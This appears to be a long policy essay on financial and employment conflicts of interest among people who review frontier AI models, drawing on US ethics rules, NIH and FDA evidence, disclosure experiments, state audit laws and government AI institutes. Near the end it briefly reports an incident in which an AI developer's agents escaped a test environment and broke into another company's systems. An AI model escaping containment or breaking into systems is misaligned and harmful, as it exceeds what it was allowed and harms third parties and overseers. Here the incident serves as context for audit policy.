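A listing can thus make a small holding exempt immediately, even though the owner has as much to gain as before and may still be under a lock-up. A holding can also lose its exemption when its value rises. In an example from the regulation, an employee's stock rises from under $15,000 to $17,500, and he must withdraw from the matter, sell the excess or seek a waiver. If shares in an AI company rise quickly, a member's annual declaration could soon be out of date.

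If an interest is too large to be exempt, an agency can grant a waiver in one of two ways. The first is to decide that the interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the employee's integrity. The official making that decision may consider the value of the holding, its share of the employee's wealth, the employee's role and how much the agency needs that person. Testimony to the employee's good character is not a valid reason for a waiver.

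The other kind of waiver, available only to special government employees on advisory committees, requires the official to certify that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. A federal AI board that only gave advice could use this waiver to appoint a rare expert who holds private shares. A board that could forbid releases probably could not, because it would no longer be an advisory committee, and would instead have to show that the stake was unlikely to affect the member's integrity. The public can request a copy of either kind of waiver, though the agency may withhold some details.

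Agencies can also be stricter than the general rule and ban certain investments outright, as nuclear regulators do with a list of prohibited securities.

### The health-research rules

US health research has separate rules that are also stricter about private shares. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Promoting Objectivity in Research* (2018) requires scientists with grants from the US Public Health Service to tell their institution about any significant financial interest related to their work there. Any equity in a private company is significant, while an interest in a listed company is significant if the value of the scientist's shares plus any payments from the company over the past year exceeds $5,000. The current Code of Federal Regulations applies the same $5,000 threshold to scientists working under research contracts.

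The rule for scientists who run drug trials sets a higher threshold for listed companies, $50,000, but again none for private ones. A reason for the difference appears in the rule's text on FindLaw, which covers any interest "whose value cannot be readily determined through reference to public prices". Funding rounds and tender offers do produce valuations of private companies, but these may be months old and a poor guide to what a former employee could get for their shares today.

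Under the grant rule, the institution decides whether a scientist's significant interest could directly and significantly affect the research and, if so, how to reduce or remove the conflict. The interest does not automatically disqualify the scientist. An AI board could combine the two approaches by requiring members to declare all equity in private companies, however small, and applying a stricter test before letting them vote.

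### How much a decision can be worth

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that a reviewer owns 0.001% of a company worth $1 trillion:

$1,000,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = $10,000,000

If the board's decision moves the company's value by 1%, a reviewer with $10 million in equity gains or loses $100,000. A $15,000 holding, the most that federal law exempts when a company is a party, would change by $150.

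The 1% is an assumption. A short delay to a minor product might not affect the share price, while blocking the release of a company's main model could lower it by far more than 1%. The reviewer also has only one vote, but if that vote decided the outcome in one case in five, the expected effect of voting one way instead of the other would be $20,000, which is still a lot of money for a single decision.

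Options can give a reviewer a stronger financial incentive than shares of the same value. If a reviewer can buy shares for $80 when they are worth $100, the profit is $20 per share. A 1% fall in the share price, to $99, cuts that profit by 5%, to $19. On options with a total profit of $10 million, the reviewer would lose $500,000. But an early employee whose options have a very low purchase price faces much the same risk as an ordinary shareholder.

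A stake in a competitor may instead bias a reviewer toward refusal. If blocking the model raised a competitor's value by 0.5%, a reviewer with $10 million of that competitor's shares would gain $50,000. A reviewer who also held $10 million of the developer's shares would lose $100,000 on those, and so would still be better off if the board approved the model. But a refusal might also convince investors that boards will be strict with everyone, and the competitor's shares could fall too. Because the direction of the bias is hard to predict, a board needs to know about its members' holdings in every major AI company, including those it isn't currently reviewing.

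Brundage and colleagues recommend requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships. A useful equity disclosure would include the form of the stake, its approximate value, its share of the person's wealth, any restrictions on selling, and the expected date of the next chance to sell. A board needs these details whether it restricts every member's shares or only those of lead auditors.

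### Sale, trust, pledge or forfeiture

Selling the equity is the cleanest remedy for a financial conflict of interest. Under the federal rules, employees may take part in a matter once they have sold the shares that disqualified them from it. Selling does not remove conflicts that come from friendships with former colleagues, equity the employees couldn't sell, or equity a spouse owns.

Tax can make a sale expensive, especially for early employees who paid almost nothing for their shares. An executive-branch employee whose agency directs them to sell may be able to defer the tax if, before selling, they obtain a certificate of divestiture, which officially confirms that the sale is needed to avoid a conflict. If tax took 25% of a $10 million gain, deferral would leave the employee with another $2.5 million to reinvest. Reviewers who work for nonprofit evaluators do not get this relief, and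 a board that wants them to sell may have to accept that some will refuse.

In a blind trust, an independent trustee controls a person's investments and doesn't tell them what the trust buys or sells, but the owner still knows what they put in. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the trustee to tell a federal employee when the trust has sold all of an original asset, so until then the employee can assume the trust still holds it. The rules also require that assets entering the trust be free of restrictions on their sale, unless the Office of Government Ethics approves an exception. Private AI shares would usually need an exception, and if the trustee can't sell them, the reviewer will still know which company they own. A blind trust is therefore a poor remedy for conflicts of interest from private shares, though it can work for a varied portfolio of listed shares.

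A binding pledge to donate shares, like the one Barnes made, reduces what the owner stands to gain personally. With an 80% pledge, a reviewer with the illustrative $10 million stake would keep $2 million, and a 1% change in the company's value would gain or lose them $20,000 instead of $100,000. Charities that the reviewer presumably cares about would gain or lose the other $80,000, and some people might fight harder for a cause than for their own money. Pledging all the shares would remove the personal financial motive but not the charitable one, and a promise that isn't legally binding removes neither.

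Federal law has no exemption for shares that a reviewer has pledged to donate. Even a completed donation can leave a conflict if the reviewer helps to run the charity that receives the shares. An unpaid director of a charity may disregard its publicly traded investments if, among other conditions, the director has no part in choosing them, but this exemption does not cover private shares. A reviewer who gave private AI shares to a family foundation and then sat on its board could therefore still be disqualified. Giving the shares to a charity in which the reviewer has no role would be safer, if the company permits the transfer.

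Forfeiting equity, or giving it up for nothing, avoids the wait for a tender offer as long as the company will take the equity back. It removes the financial interest completely, but few people would give up millions of dollars to join a review board, and those who did might be unusual in other ways. Forfeiture is more realistic for people who have only a small holding left or haven't yet received their equity. A developer could, for example, pay its internal safety reviewers cash equal in value to the shares other employees get. If it withheld the shares without compensation, safety work would pay less than building models, and the company might have more trouble hiring good reviewers.

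### Index funds and other indirect holdings

Many people with a retirement account own small stakes in several AI companies through index funds. A board that banned such holdings would exclude many candidates over very small conflicts. If a reviewer had $500,000 in a fund that kept 4% of its money in one developer, their indirect stake would be $20,000, and a 1% change in the developer's value would change that stake by $200.

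Federal law exempts diversified mutual funds regardless of how much a person has invested in them. A fund with a policy of concentrating on one industry does not count as diversified, so a broad US index fund would normally qualify and an AI fund would not. Holdings in industry funds are exempt only up to $50,000, counting all funds in the same industry together. In one of the regulation's examples, an employee with $35,000 in a health-care fund loses the exemption because a spouse has $40,000 in another.

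Venture capital funds need separate treatment. They often hold large stakes in a few private companies, and most are not registered as mutual funds, so the exemptions for mutual funds would not apply. A reviewer who has invested in one may have a substantial interest in a developer without owning its shares directly. An academic could have a similar interest if their university invests part of its endowment in such a fund, though the effect on any one professor would usually be remote.

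### Whether shareholders can be credible critics

Some shareholders reply that their equity makes them more believable when they warn of danger, because they would lose money if people listened. This argument has some merit. Employees who ask their colleagues to delay a release can point out that the delay would cost them too, and colleagues with the same kind of shares will understand the loss.

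The argument is less convincing to the public. Outsiders often can't tell which decision would benefit a company, and some believe that developers exaggerate the dangers of AI to make their products seem more powerful. The argument also applies only to warnings. A review board has to approve models as well as block them, and equity makes a shareholder's vote to approve less credible. A board can't choose its members according to the verdict they will reach, but it could let shareholders answer questions without voting, as IRB members with a conflict may do.

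Shares are one of the few sources of bias that a person can get rid of entirely, provided that the company lets them. Some people argue that shares matter little compared with the influence of friends, colleagues and a prestigious job. They may be right about friends, but a board can't make members give up their friendships. Some also say that they have never thought about their equity while making a decision, but people are not reliable judges of what influences them.

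## Whether to exclude, recuse or disclose

Some conflicts of interest remain even after a reviewer has sold every share the company lets them sell. A board can keep such a person off (exclusion), have them step aside from particular cases (recusal), or let them take part once they have declared the tie (disclosure). With exclusion, the board loses everything the person knows. With recusal, it loses that knowledge only in some cases, but these tend to be the ones where it is most useful, since a former OpenAI researcher knows more about OpenAI's models than about anyone else's. With disclosure, the board keeps the person's knowledge but also their bias.

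The choice between exclusion, recusal and disclosure depends on how much conflicted experts know that others don't, how much their ties influence their votes, and whether disclosing a tie helps. The best evidence comes from grant panels, drug committees and laboratory experiments, so a board has to judge how much of it applies to AI.

### Grant reviewers who know the applicant's field

Panels of working scientists score grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, the economist Danielle Li (2013) used 93,558 of these applications to separate the effect of reviewers' expertise from that of their bias. She counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

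To measure the quality of rejected applications as well as funded ones, Li matched each application to papers that the applicant published on the same topic within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them. She then counted how often other scientists later cited those papers. Good scientists attract more citations from everyone, including reviewers, so simply comparing applicants by how many reviewers had cited them would have made merit look like favouritism. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent panel members. Permanent members have more influence than temporary ones but similar scientific records.

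Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4%. Li attributed 0.5 points of this to bias, about the same advantage as submitting a proposal a quarter of a standard deviation better. But panels were over 50% more responsive to quality when an applicant worked in a permanent member's area. A weak proposal could do worse with a related reviewer, who was better able to see its faults.

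Reviewers' expertise helped slightly more than their bias hurt. Li simulated what the panels would have funded if they had treated related applicants as unrelated. About 2.7% of applications would have had a different result, and the funded research would have produced 2 to 3% fewer citations and publications. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), reports that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss from excluding closely linked reviewers at around 3%.

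The differences between panels were larger than this. In the 2013 draft, an application one standard deviation better than another was 6.3% more likely to get funding from the median panel and 13.3% more likely to get it from the panel at the 75th percentile. In the bottom quarter to third of panels, better applications did worse. Ignoring relatedness would have lowered the median panel's figure from 6.3% to 4.7%. Someone staffing a board might therefore gain more from finding members with good judgement than from perfecting the conflict policy.

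Li's draft also includes a model of when a biased expert is still worth hearing. A committee wants to approve a proposal only if its quality exceeds some threshold, *U*. An expert who gets a private benefit, *B*, from approval will recommend anything whose expected quality exceeds *U* − *B*. Suppose, for illustration, that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, that *U* is 70, and that the expert can see the quality exactly:

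| Expert's private benefit (*B*) | Recommends everything above | Average quality of what they recommend | Share of the value of unbiased advice lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 85 | none |
| 10 | 60 | 80 | 11% |
| 20 | 50 | 75 | 44% |
| 30 | 40 | 70 | all |

Doubling an expert's bias quadruples the loss, and when the bias exceeds 30, the committee does better to ignore the expert. A board can therefore tolerate many small ties, but a few large ones can make an expert's advice worthless.

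The NIH bias was small partly because the agency had already barred coauthors, advisers and colleagues of the applicant from the discussion and the vote. Li measured intellectual closeness, so her results don't show that an expert with money at stake would also be worth keeping. Closeness doesn't always lead to favour. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues assigned evaluators to research proposals at random and found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research* (2016) cites a similar finding from blinded review. NIH reviewers knew whose application they were reading, which may explain the difference. An expert sees more faults but may forgive them in a scientist they admire. The same could happen on an AI board, which can't hide which company built a model.

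Inside knowledge is probably more useful to an AI board than to a grant panel, because much of what matters about an unreleased model isn't in any published paper. Bias probably does more harm too, because one member of a seven-person board has much more influence than one of the 30 reviewers at a typical NIH panel meeting. About two of those 30 had cited a given applicant. A poor grant wastes an average of $1.7 million, but approving a dangerous release could harm people who had no part in the decision.

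### Votes on drug advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about drugs before it decides. Many of these experts have worked for drug companies. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Genevieve Pham-Kanter, 2014) compares the votes of members who had financial ties to the drug's sponsor with the votes of members who had none. It covers 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

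The study reports odds ratios, which are easier to follow as percentages. If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of voting for the sponsor, the results would translate as follows:

| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 54% |
| To the sponsor alone | 1.49 | 60% |
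| A seat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone | 4.97 | 83% |

Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) reports that members who owned part of only the sponsor, or who were paid to speak for it, were also more likely to vote in its favour. Members who had received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support the sponsor than members without ties. Consulting was the most common conflict, at 34% of those reported, followed by ownership at 25%.

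The figures are too imprecise to show that a reviewer with ties to several companies is safe because the ties cancel out. A rough calculation from the published p-values gives a range of about 0.8 to 1.8 for members with ties to both sides, which includes the 1.49 for members with ties to the sponsor alone. The advisory board figure could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 15. The study is also observational, so the bias may have come before the advisory board seat, because a company may invite people who already like its drugs. A review board deciding who gets a vote has reason to worry about bias whether or not the seat caused it.

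*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), a systematic review of 18 studies, found mixed evidence on whether members' conflicts affected their votes. Some of the studies found no significant link. The FDA had at least checked these members for conflicts. It does this by comparing members' disclosure forms with the federal rules on financial interests, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

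The review found a much more consistent pattern among members of the public who spoke at the meetings. The odds of favourable testimony were 3.0 to 6.1 times as high for speakers with financial conflicts as for other speakers. This matters for recusal because a common compromise is to let a conflicted expert answer questions but not vote. Public speakers choose to come, often to make a case, so they are probably more one-sided than an expert the board has summoned. Even so, a board that hears a conflicted witness should ask about the financial tie first and check the answers with someone else.

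Conflicts can also reach a board through a member's organisation. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) note that the FDA has paid less attention to representatives whose advocacy groups take money from drug companies than to its scientific members. An AI board could make the same mistake if it asked members on its forms about their own income but not about their employer's funders.

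Ties to several companies are more worrying in AI review than in drug review. Two makers of competing drugs have opposite interests in a vote on one of the drugs, so a consultant to both has a reason to be fair. AI developers also compete, but they share an interest in fast approvals and limited scrutiny. A reviewer who earns money from all of them may therefore be too lenient with every one, even without having a favourite.

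### What happens when people declare a conflict

Disclosure is the easiest of the three remedies to apply. It works only if people who learn of a conflict adjust for it correctly, and if the person who declares it doesn't become more biased as a result. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested both conditions with jars of coins. Some volunteers estimated how much money was in each jar after a brief look from a distance. Others acted as advisers, who could examine the jars closely and suggest a figure.

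The experimenters paid some advisers according to how accurate the estimates were, and these advisers suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the estimates were high suggested about $20 when the estimators didn't know about this incentive and about $24 when they did. Estimators who knew discounted the advice, but by less than the advisers had raised it, and they earned less than they would have without disclosure.

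The researchers offered two explanations for the higher figures. Advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect listeners to apply. They may also feel it is acceptable to push their own interest once the listener has been warned. Their 2011 paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found evidence of both, and also found that people discounted biased advice more effectively when they could compare it directly with unbiased advice.

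Later experiments have not always found that disclosure backfires. *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters, 2013) states its result in its title. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that disclosure helped when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict, because many avoided one so that they would have nothing to disclose. That benefit could carry over to AI review boards, since a reviewer who knows that a board will publish her holdings has a reason to sell them before she applies.

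Experience doesn't seem to make people much better at using disclosures. In a randomised trial of 1,480 manuscripts, published in the *BMJ* in 2019, Leslie John and colleagues gave some reviewers at a medical journal the authors' conflict-of-interest statements and withheld them from others. The statements had no detectable effect on the reviewers' ratings. A reader who knows that a conflict exists still doesn't know which conclusion it has distorted, or by how much.

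The experiment with coins in a jar differs greatly from a safety review. Its volunteers were strangers, whereas board members meet repeatedly, have reputations to lose, and can question each other and check a colleague's claims against the evidence. The public has none of these advantages when it reads a board's verdict, so a published list of conflicts helps outsiders less than it helps fellow members. A board that relies on disclosure should ask for the conflicted member's opinion in writing and compare it with one from an expert without the conflict.

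### Rules that AI auditors have proposed

Brundage and colleagues set different rules for different roles, to avoid excluding every expert who owns equity in a developer. Lead auditors, who take responsibility for the whole audit, should hold no direct equity in the company under review and should disclose indirect interests. Others on the audit may hold equity but should disclose it. Where a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, recent employees of a developer could work as subcontractors with a narrow technical task instead of leading the audit.

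This approach fits the evidence fairly well. It keeps the expert's knowledge and limits the influence of their bias. The paper acknowledges an obvious loophole, which is that a lead auditor with no conflicts could act as a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. It suggests having lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. But a signature helps only if the lead auditor understands the work well enough to challenge it. The proposed ban also covers only the company under review, so a board that adopts it should add a rule about shares in rivals.

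For audit firms, the paper recommends avoiding material dependence on one client's money and keeping auditing strictly separate from work such as consulting. Other industries often cap one client's share of a firm's annual fees at 10% or 15%. According to the paper, these limits probably would not suit frontier AI because there are so few clients. A firm with five equal clients and no other income gets 20% of its fees from each. It would need seven to stay below 15%, and eleven to stay below 10%. It could also reduce its dependence by taking on other kinds of work, but that would leave it less specialised.

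A limit on fees does not address dependence on access. METR takes no payment from developers, so it would meet any limit. A board could also ask each evaluator what share of its planned work would stop if one developer withdrew its cooperation, which would reveal more than the share of its income that comes from fees.

AEF-1, the voluntary standard for evaluators, has similar independence requirements. According to Brundage and colleagues, it prohibits payment that depends on the results and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence on the company. The payment rule removes the most direct incentive to favor the company, but evaluators may still hope to be hired again, which is why Brundage and colleagues say fixed fees alone are not enough. They also allow exceptions to normal independence practice while experts are scarce, provided that auditors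 justify and prominently disclose them.

### Rules in legislation

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, which requires annual audits, on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the audits take it significantly further than the California and New York laws. Those two states require large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* points out that this lets developers describe their own commitments and does not require them to have an audit.

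The Illinois law bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An audit firm can therefore qualify by bringing in specialists, which leaves room for the narrow roles that Brundage and colleagues propose.

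The ban works in both directions, so it would stop a developer from hiring an auditor it partly owns. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* summarises it as allowing no financial interest other than payment for the service. On that reading, a firm that also earned money by promoting the developer's products, as Accenture does for Anthropic, would probably not qualify. Free use of a developer's models is harder to classify. So are the personal investments of an audit firm's staff, since the person leading the audit could own shares in a developer even if the firm had no financial interest in it. To be safe, a firm could apply the stricter rule for lead auditors to its own staff.

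The audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large. Before the bill became law, the technology trade association NetChoice objected, in *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), that such audits had no certified auditors, recognised standards or established methods, although companies could face penalties of up to $3 million. The objection has some force, since Brundage and colleagues, who want audits, also write that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist. But it is more a reason to develop standards before 2028 than to drop the independence rule, which doesn't depend on them.

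Other proposals would put a public body between the developer and its reviewer. The 2025 text of California's SB 813 would have had the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, based partly on their independence from the AI industry. AB 1405, also from 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors and limits on their taking jobs with companies they had audited. Legislators often rewrite such clauses, so anyone borrowing from them should check the latest version. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would license verification organisations. This could give a regulator a stronger way to enforce conflict rules, because an organisation without a licence couldn't do the work.

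A reviewer can satisfy all of these rules, including selling any shares, and still have little independence if the company restricts the review. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

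### Which rule to apply

The rule should get stricter as a person's tie gets larger and as they get more power over the verdict. It can be looser when nobody else could supply the knowledge, which depends on the task. Goyal and colleagues tested how much access to a model's internal workings improved three kinds of audit. Access made little difference to estimates of whether a model treated two groups equally, for which more data and computing power were more useful. It was decisive for detecting whether a developer had tampered with the model's reported answers. The first two experiments used small models that the researchers had trained themselves, so the results may not hold for frontier systems. Still, a board doesn't need a conflicted expert for a question it can answer from outside the company.

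Recusal works only if someone technically competent is left to review the model. If a board's three technical members all came from the same developer, none can review that developer's models. If they came from three different developers, at least two can always take part.

The table applies these points to individual reviewers. The two-year period is a judgement, since the evidence above doesn't show how long a former employee's loyalty or resentment lasts. An adviser here is someone who does a defined technical task or answers questions but has no vote.

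| Conflict | Voting member or lead reviewer | Adviser | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current job at the company under review | Exclude from the board | Answers questions as a company witness | The employer can reward or punish them |
| Current job at a rival | Exclude from the board | General questions only, with no confidential files | They could gain from a delay or from the files |
| Left the company within two years | Recuse from its cases | One defined task, with disclosure | Their knowledge is fresh, but so are their loyalties and grievances |
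| Left longer ago and holds no equity | Disclose | Disclose | The knowledge is probably worth more than the remaining bias |
| Shares or options in the company or a rival | Sell before joining; if that is impossible, recuse from affected cases until sold | Disclose, and have a second expert check the work | A single decision can be worth more to them than the board's pay |
| Seat on the company's advisory board, or paid work for it alone | Recuse | Answers questions, with disclosure | Exclusive ties went with favourable votes at the FDA |
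| Paid work for several developers | Disclose; recuse if one of them provides much of the income | Disclose | The ties may not cancel out, because developers share some interests |
| Needs the company's permission to test its models | Disclose, and get continued access guaranteed in writing | Same | Exclusion would remove most people who have tested unreleased models |
| Partner, close relative or current collaborator at the company | Recuse | Use someone else | They can't sell the tie, and the NIH bars collaborators too |
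| Published views on AI risk, or research close to the company's | Disclose and vote | No restriction | Li found that close reviewers were better judges as well as more favourable ones |
| Broad index fund | No action | No action | One decision barely changes its value |

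## Salaried technical staff in government institutes

A reviewing body can enforce conflict-of-interest rules most easily on its own employees. The United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union each have a government office whose salaried technical staff assess frontier models. The UK's is the AI Security Institute (AISI). The US centre opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and in autumn 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

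### The case for permanent staff

Full-time staff can start work when a developer offers a model at two weeks' notice, while an academic with a term's teaching ahead often can't. They also build up experience and test material, much of which a panel loses if it disbands after each case. A team that has run the same tests on twenty models from several companies can tell whether a result is unusual, and it can keep a private set of test questions that no developer has trained on.

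Government staff can also face criminal penalties for breaking conflict-of-interest rules, as under section 208, the US law on officials' financial interests, whereas a nonprofit can usually only dismiss an employee who breaks its policy. A civil servant's salary also doesn't depend on a developer hiring the institute again.

Civil servants may still depend on the developer's cooperation. The UK and US institutes test unreleased models under voluntary agreements, so a company can refuse them access, as it can refuse METR. The AI Office has been in a stronger position since August 2026, when the Commission gained powers to demand information and access to models, fine developers, and require them to withdraw a model from the EU market.

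### Staff and budgets

AISI reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that AISI has almost six times the US centre's funding and more than three times its staff. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the US budget at one-eighth of the British one. The funding comparisons differ mainly because the Associated Press counts only the $10 million a year the centre receives from Congress, while Transformer adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

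By Transformer's figures, the UK institute has nearly twice as much money per employee as the US centre. It can spend this on computing and outside research as well as salaries, and the results may already be visible. Transformer notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre. However, the US centre may have reported findings that the developers left out.

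The Commission has put the AI Office's staff at more than 125. That number includes lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and only some of the technical staff work on the most capable models. The Office's costs come out of larger Commission budgets, so its spending is hard to compare with that of the other two.

| | UK AISI | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical | Less than a third of AISI's total | More than 125, including non-technical |
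| Annual funding | £66 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | Part of wider Commission budgets |
| Usual top salary for technical staff | £145,000 | Just under $200,000 | Roughly €100,000 basic pay for contract staff |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Legal powers over models for the EU market |

### Pay and hiring

In 2025 AISI advertised research posts at £65,000 to £145,000, depending on seniority. It reached the higher figures by adding a technical allowance to ordinary civil service pay. In the United States, a general cap keeps most federal salaries just below $200,000. The EU's contract staff also receive allowances and pay a low EU tax instead of national income tax, so their take-home pay is higher than the basic salary suggests.

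All three pay far less than METR's top advertised salary of $503,000, and senior researchers at the leading developers can earn more than that, including shares. A researcher who left a $600,000 package for a $195,000 government job would give up $405,000 a year.

Governments have some ways to hire faster. US agencies may use direct-hire authority for certain AI jobs, which lets them skip parts of the usual competition. The AI Office has hired technical specialists as contract agents, without the long examinations required of permanent EU officials. These contracts can generally last no more than six years, so the Office will regularly lose people it has trained. Nationality rules also limit who can apply, because the US civil service normally requires American citizenship and the Commission normally requires citizenship of a member state.

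People from AI companies do take these jobs. Paul Christiano, who led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions, is the US centre's head of AI safety. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their moves show that some experts will accept lower pay, at least for a time, though this is easier for people who have already earned a lot in industry than for recent graduates with debts.

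### Rules on shares and on leaving for industry

The US rules on shares set fixed thresholds, while the British and European ones leave more to judgement. UK civil servants must declare any holdings, including those of a spouse or partner, that they could use their official position to benefit, and must follow their department's instructions on whether to sell. EU staff may not keep an interest in a company that deals with their institution if the interest is of a kind or size that might impair their independence. Managers can adapt the British and European rules to unusual cases, such as shares that a company doesn't allow holders to sell, but may also be tempted to be lenient with a recruit who is hard to replace.

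In the US, new officials must also usually stay out of a former employer's cases for two years if the employer learned that they might be joining the government and then made them an extra payment of more than $10,000 outside its normal pay schemes. This rule could apply if a developer let a departing researcher keep shares she would normally have lost.

None of the three systems automatically bars a reviewer from joining a developer. In the US, former officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific case they worked on, and senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year. They can still take the job and advise the company behind the scenes. Many British civil servants need approval to take a related job. Approval may come with a waiting period or a ban on lobbying, but the government has little power to enforce these conditions once someone has left.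 EU staff must report any new job they plan to take within two years of leaving, and the Commission can forbid a job that relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with the institution's interests.

The EU's approach suits safety reviewers best, because a reviewer's inside knowledge of a rival's models is useful to an employer even if the reviewer never contacts the government again. A strict ban also discourages applicants, but a board could reduce this effect by paying people until it ends. Six months' pay for someone on $200,000 would cost $100,000, which is cheap if it persuades a good researcher to accept the restriction.

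### Collin Burns's four days

The US centre had a chance in April 2026 to recruit a director directly from a frontier developer. Collin Burns, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started work on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to Washington Post reporting excerpted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, writes that he was still onboarding when the Commerce Department, the centre's parent, chose someone else. Both accounts could be accurate, since he could have been onboarding during his first week of work.

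The public claim about Burns's shares comes from a social media post by Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who said that Burns gave up valuable Anthropic shares and relocated to take the job. The post leaves unclear whether Burns sold shares he owned, gave them away, or lost unvested shares by leaving early. The Commerce Department's statement on the change of director did not mention shares. Ball was not working for a developer at the time, but *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (Page, 2026) reports that he joined OpenAI two months later.

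If Ball is right, Burns had removed the conflict that federal law treats most strictly. Anthropic was still private, so even a small stake would have disqualified him from decisions about the company. His recent employment was a separate problem, because federal impartiality rules would normally have kept him out of Anthropic's cases for a year unless an ethics official allowed him to take part. Recusal would have kept the director out of his office's most urgent work, which concerned Anthropic's model Mythos. The company had just shown Mythos to a few dozen organisations but had not released it to the public because it was so good at finding security flaws.

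The Post's sources said officials were concerned about Burns's work for Anthropic because the company had been fighting with the administration, and that some senior White House figures had not been told of his selection. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a supply chain risk. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

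The sources are anonymous, but Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report, also cites officials who linked the removal to the feud. None of these accounts mentions an ethics ruling or an offer to let Burns recuse himself from Anthropic's cases. They also don't say that his time at OpenAI counted against him, and Christiano, who had also come from OpenAI, kept his job. The objection seems to have been to Anthropic in particular, and Burns could not have resolved it by selling any assets.

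### Chris Fall and the halt to published assessments

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had no such tie. He had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Donald Trump's first term and had earlier worked at the Office of Naval Research. In May he said that independent, rigorous measurement was essential to understanding frontier AI, according to Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026).

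Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, but the department had announced him in April as the centre's "next Director", without calling him acting or interim. NDTV reported that the administration gave no reason for his departure. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering who heads the centre's parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks but still had not done so in November.

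By the time Fall left, the centre had stopped publishing its assessments of AI models. In June, Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, then told the centre to halt publication while the government put the order into effect, according to the Journal. The centre kept testing models and sharing results inside government. A White House spokeswoman said many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and the whole administration was working closely together.

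Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals do the same. But the centre could leave out the dangerous details, and it had previously published assessments of Chinese models that anyone could download. The original reason for the halt has also weakened. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finished its testing framework by early August. Three months later the centre still wasn't publishing, and members of Congress had begun to ask why. The framework was also confidential when CBS News reported on it, so outsiders could not tell what standard a model had to meet.

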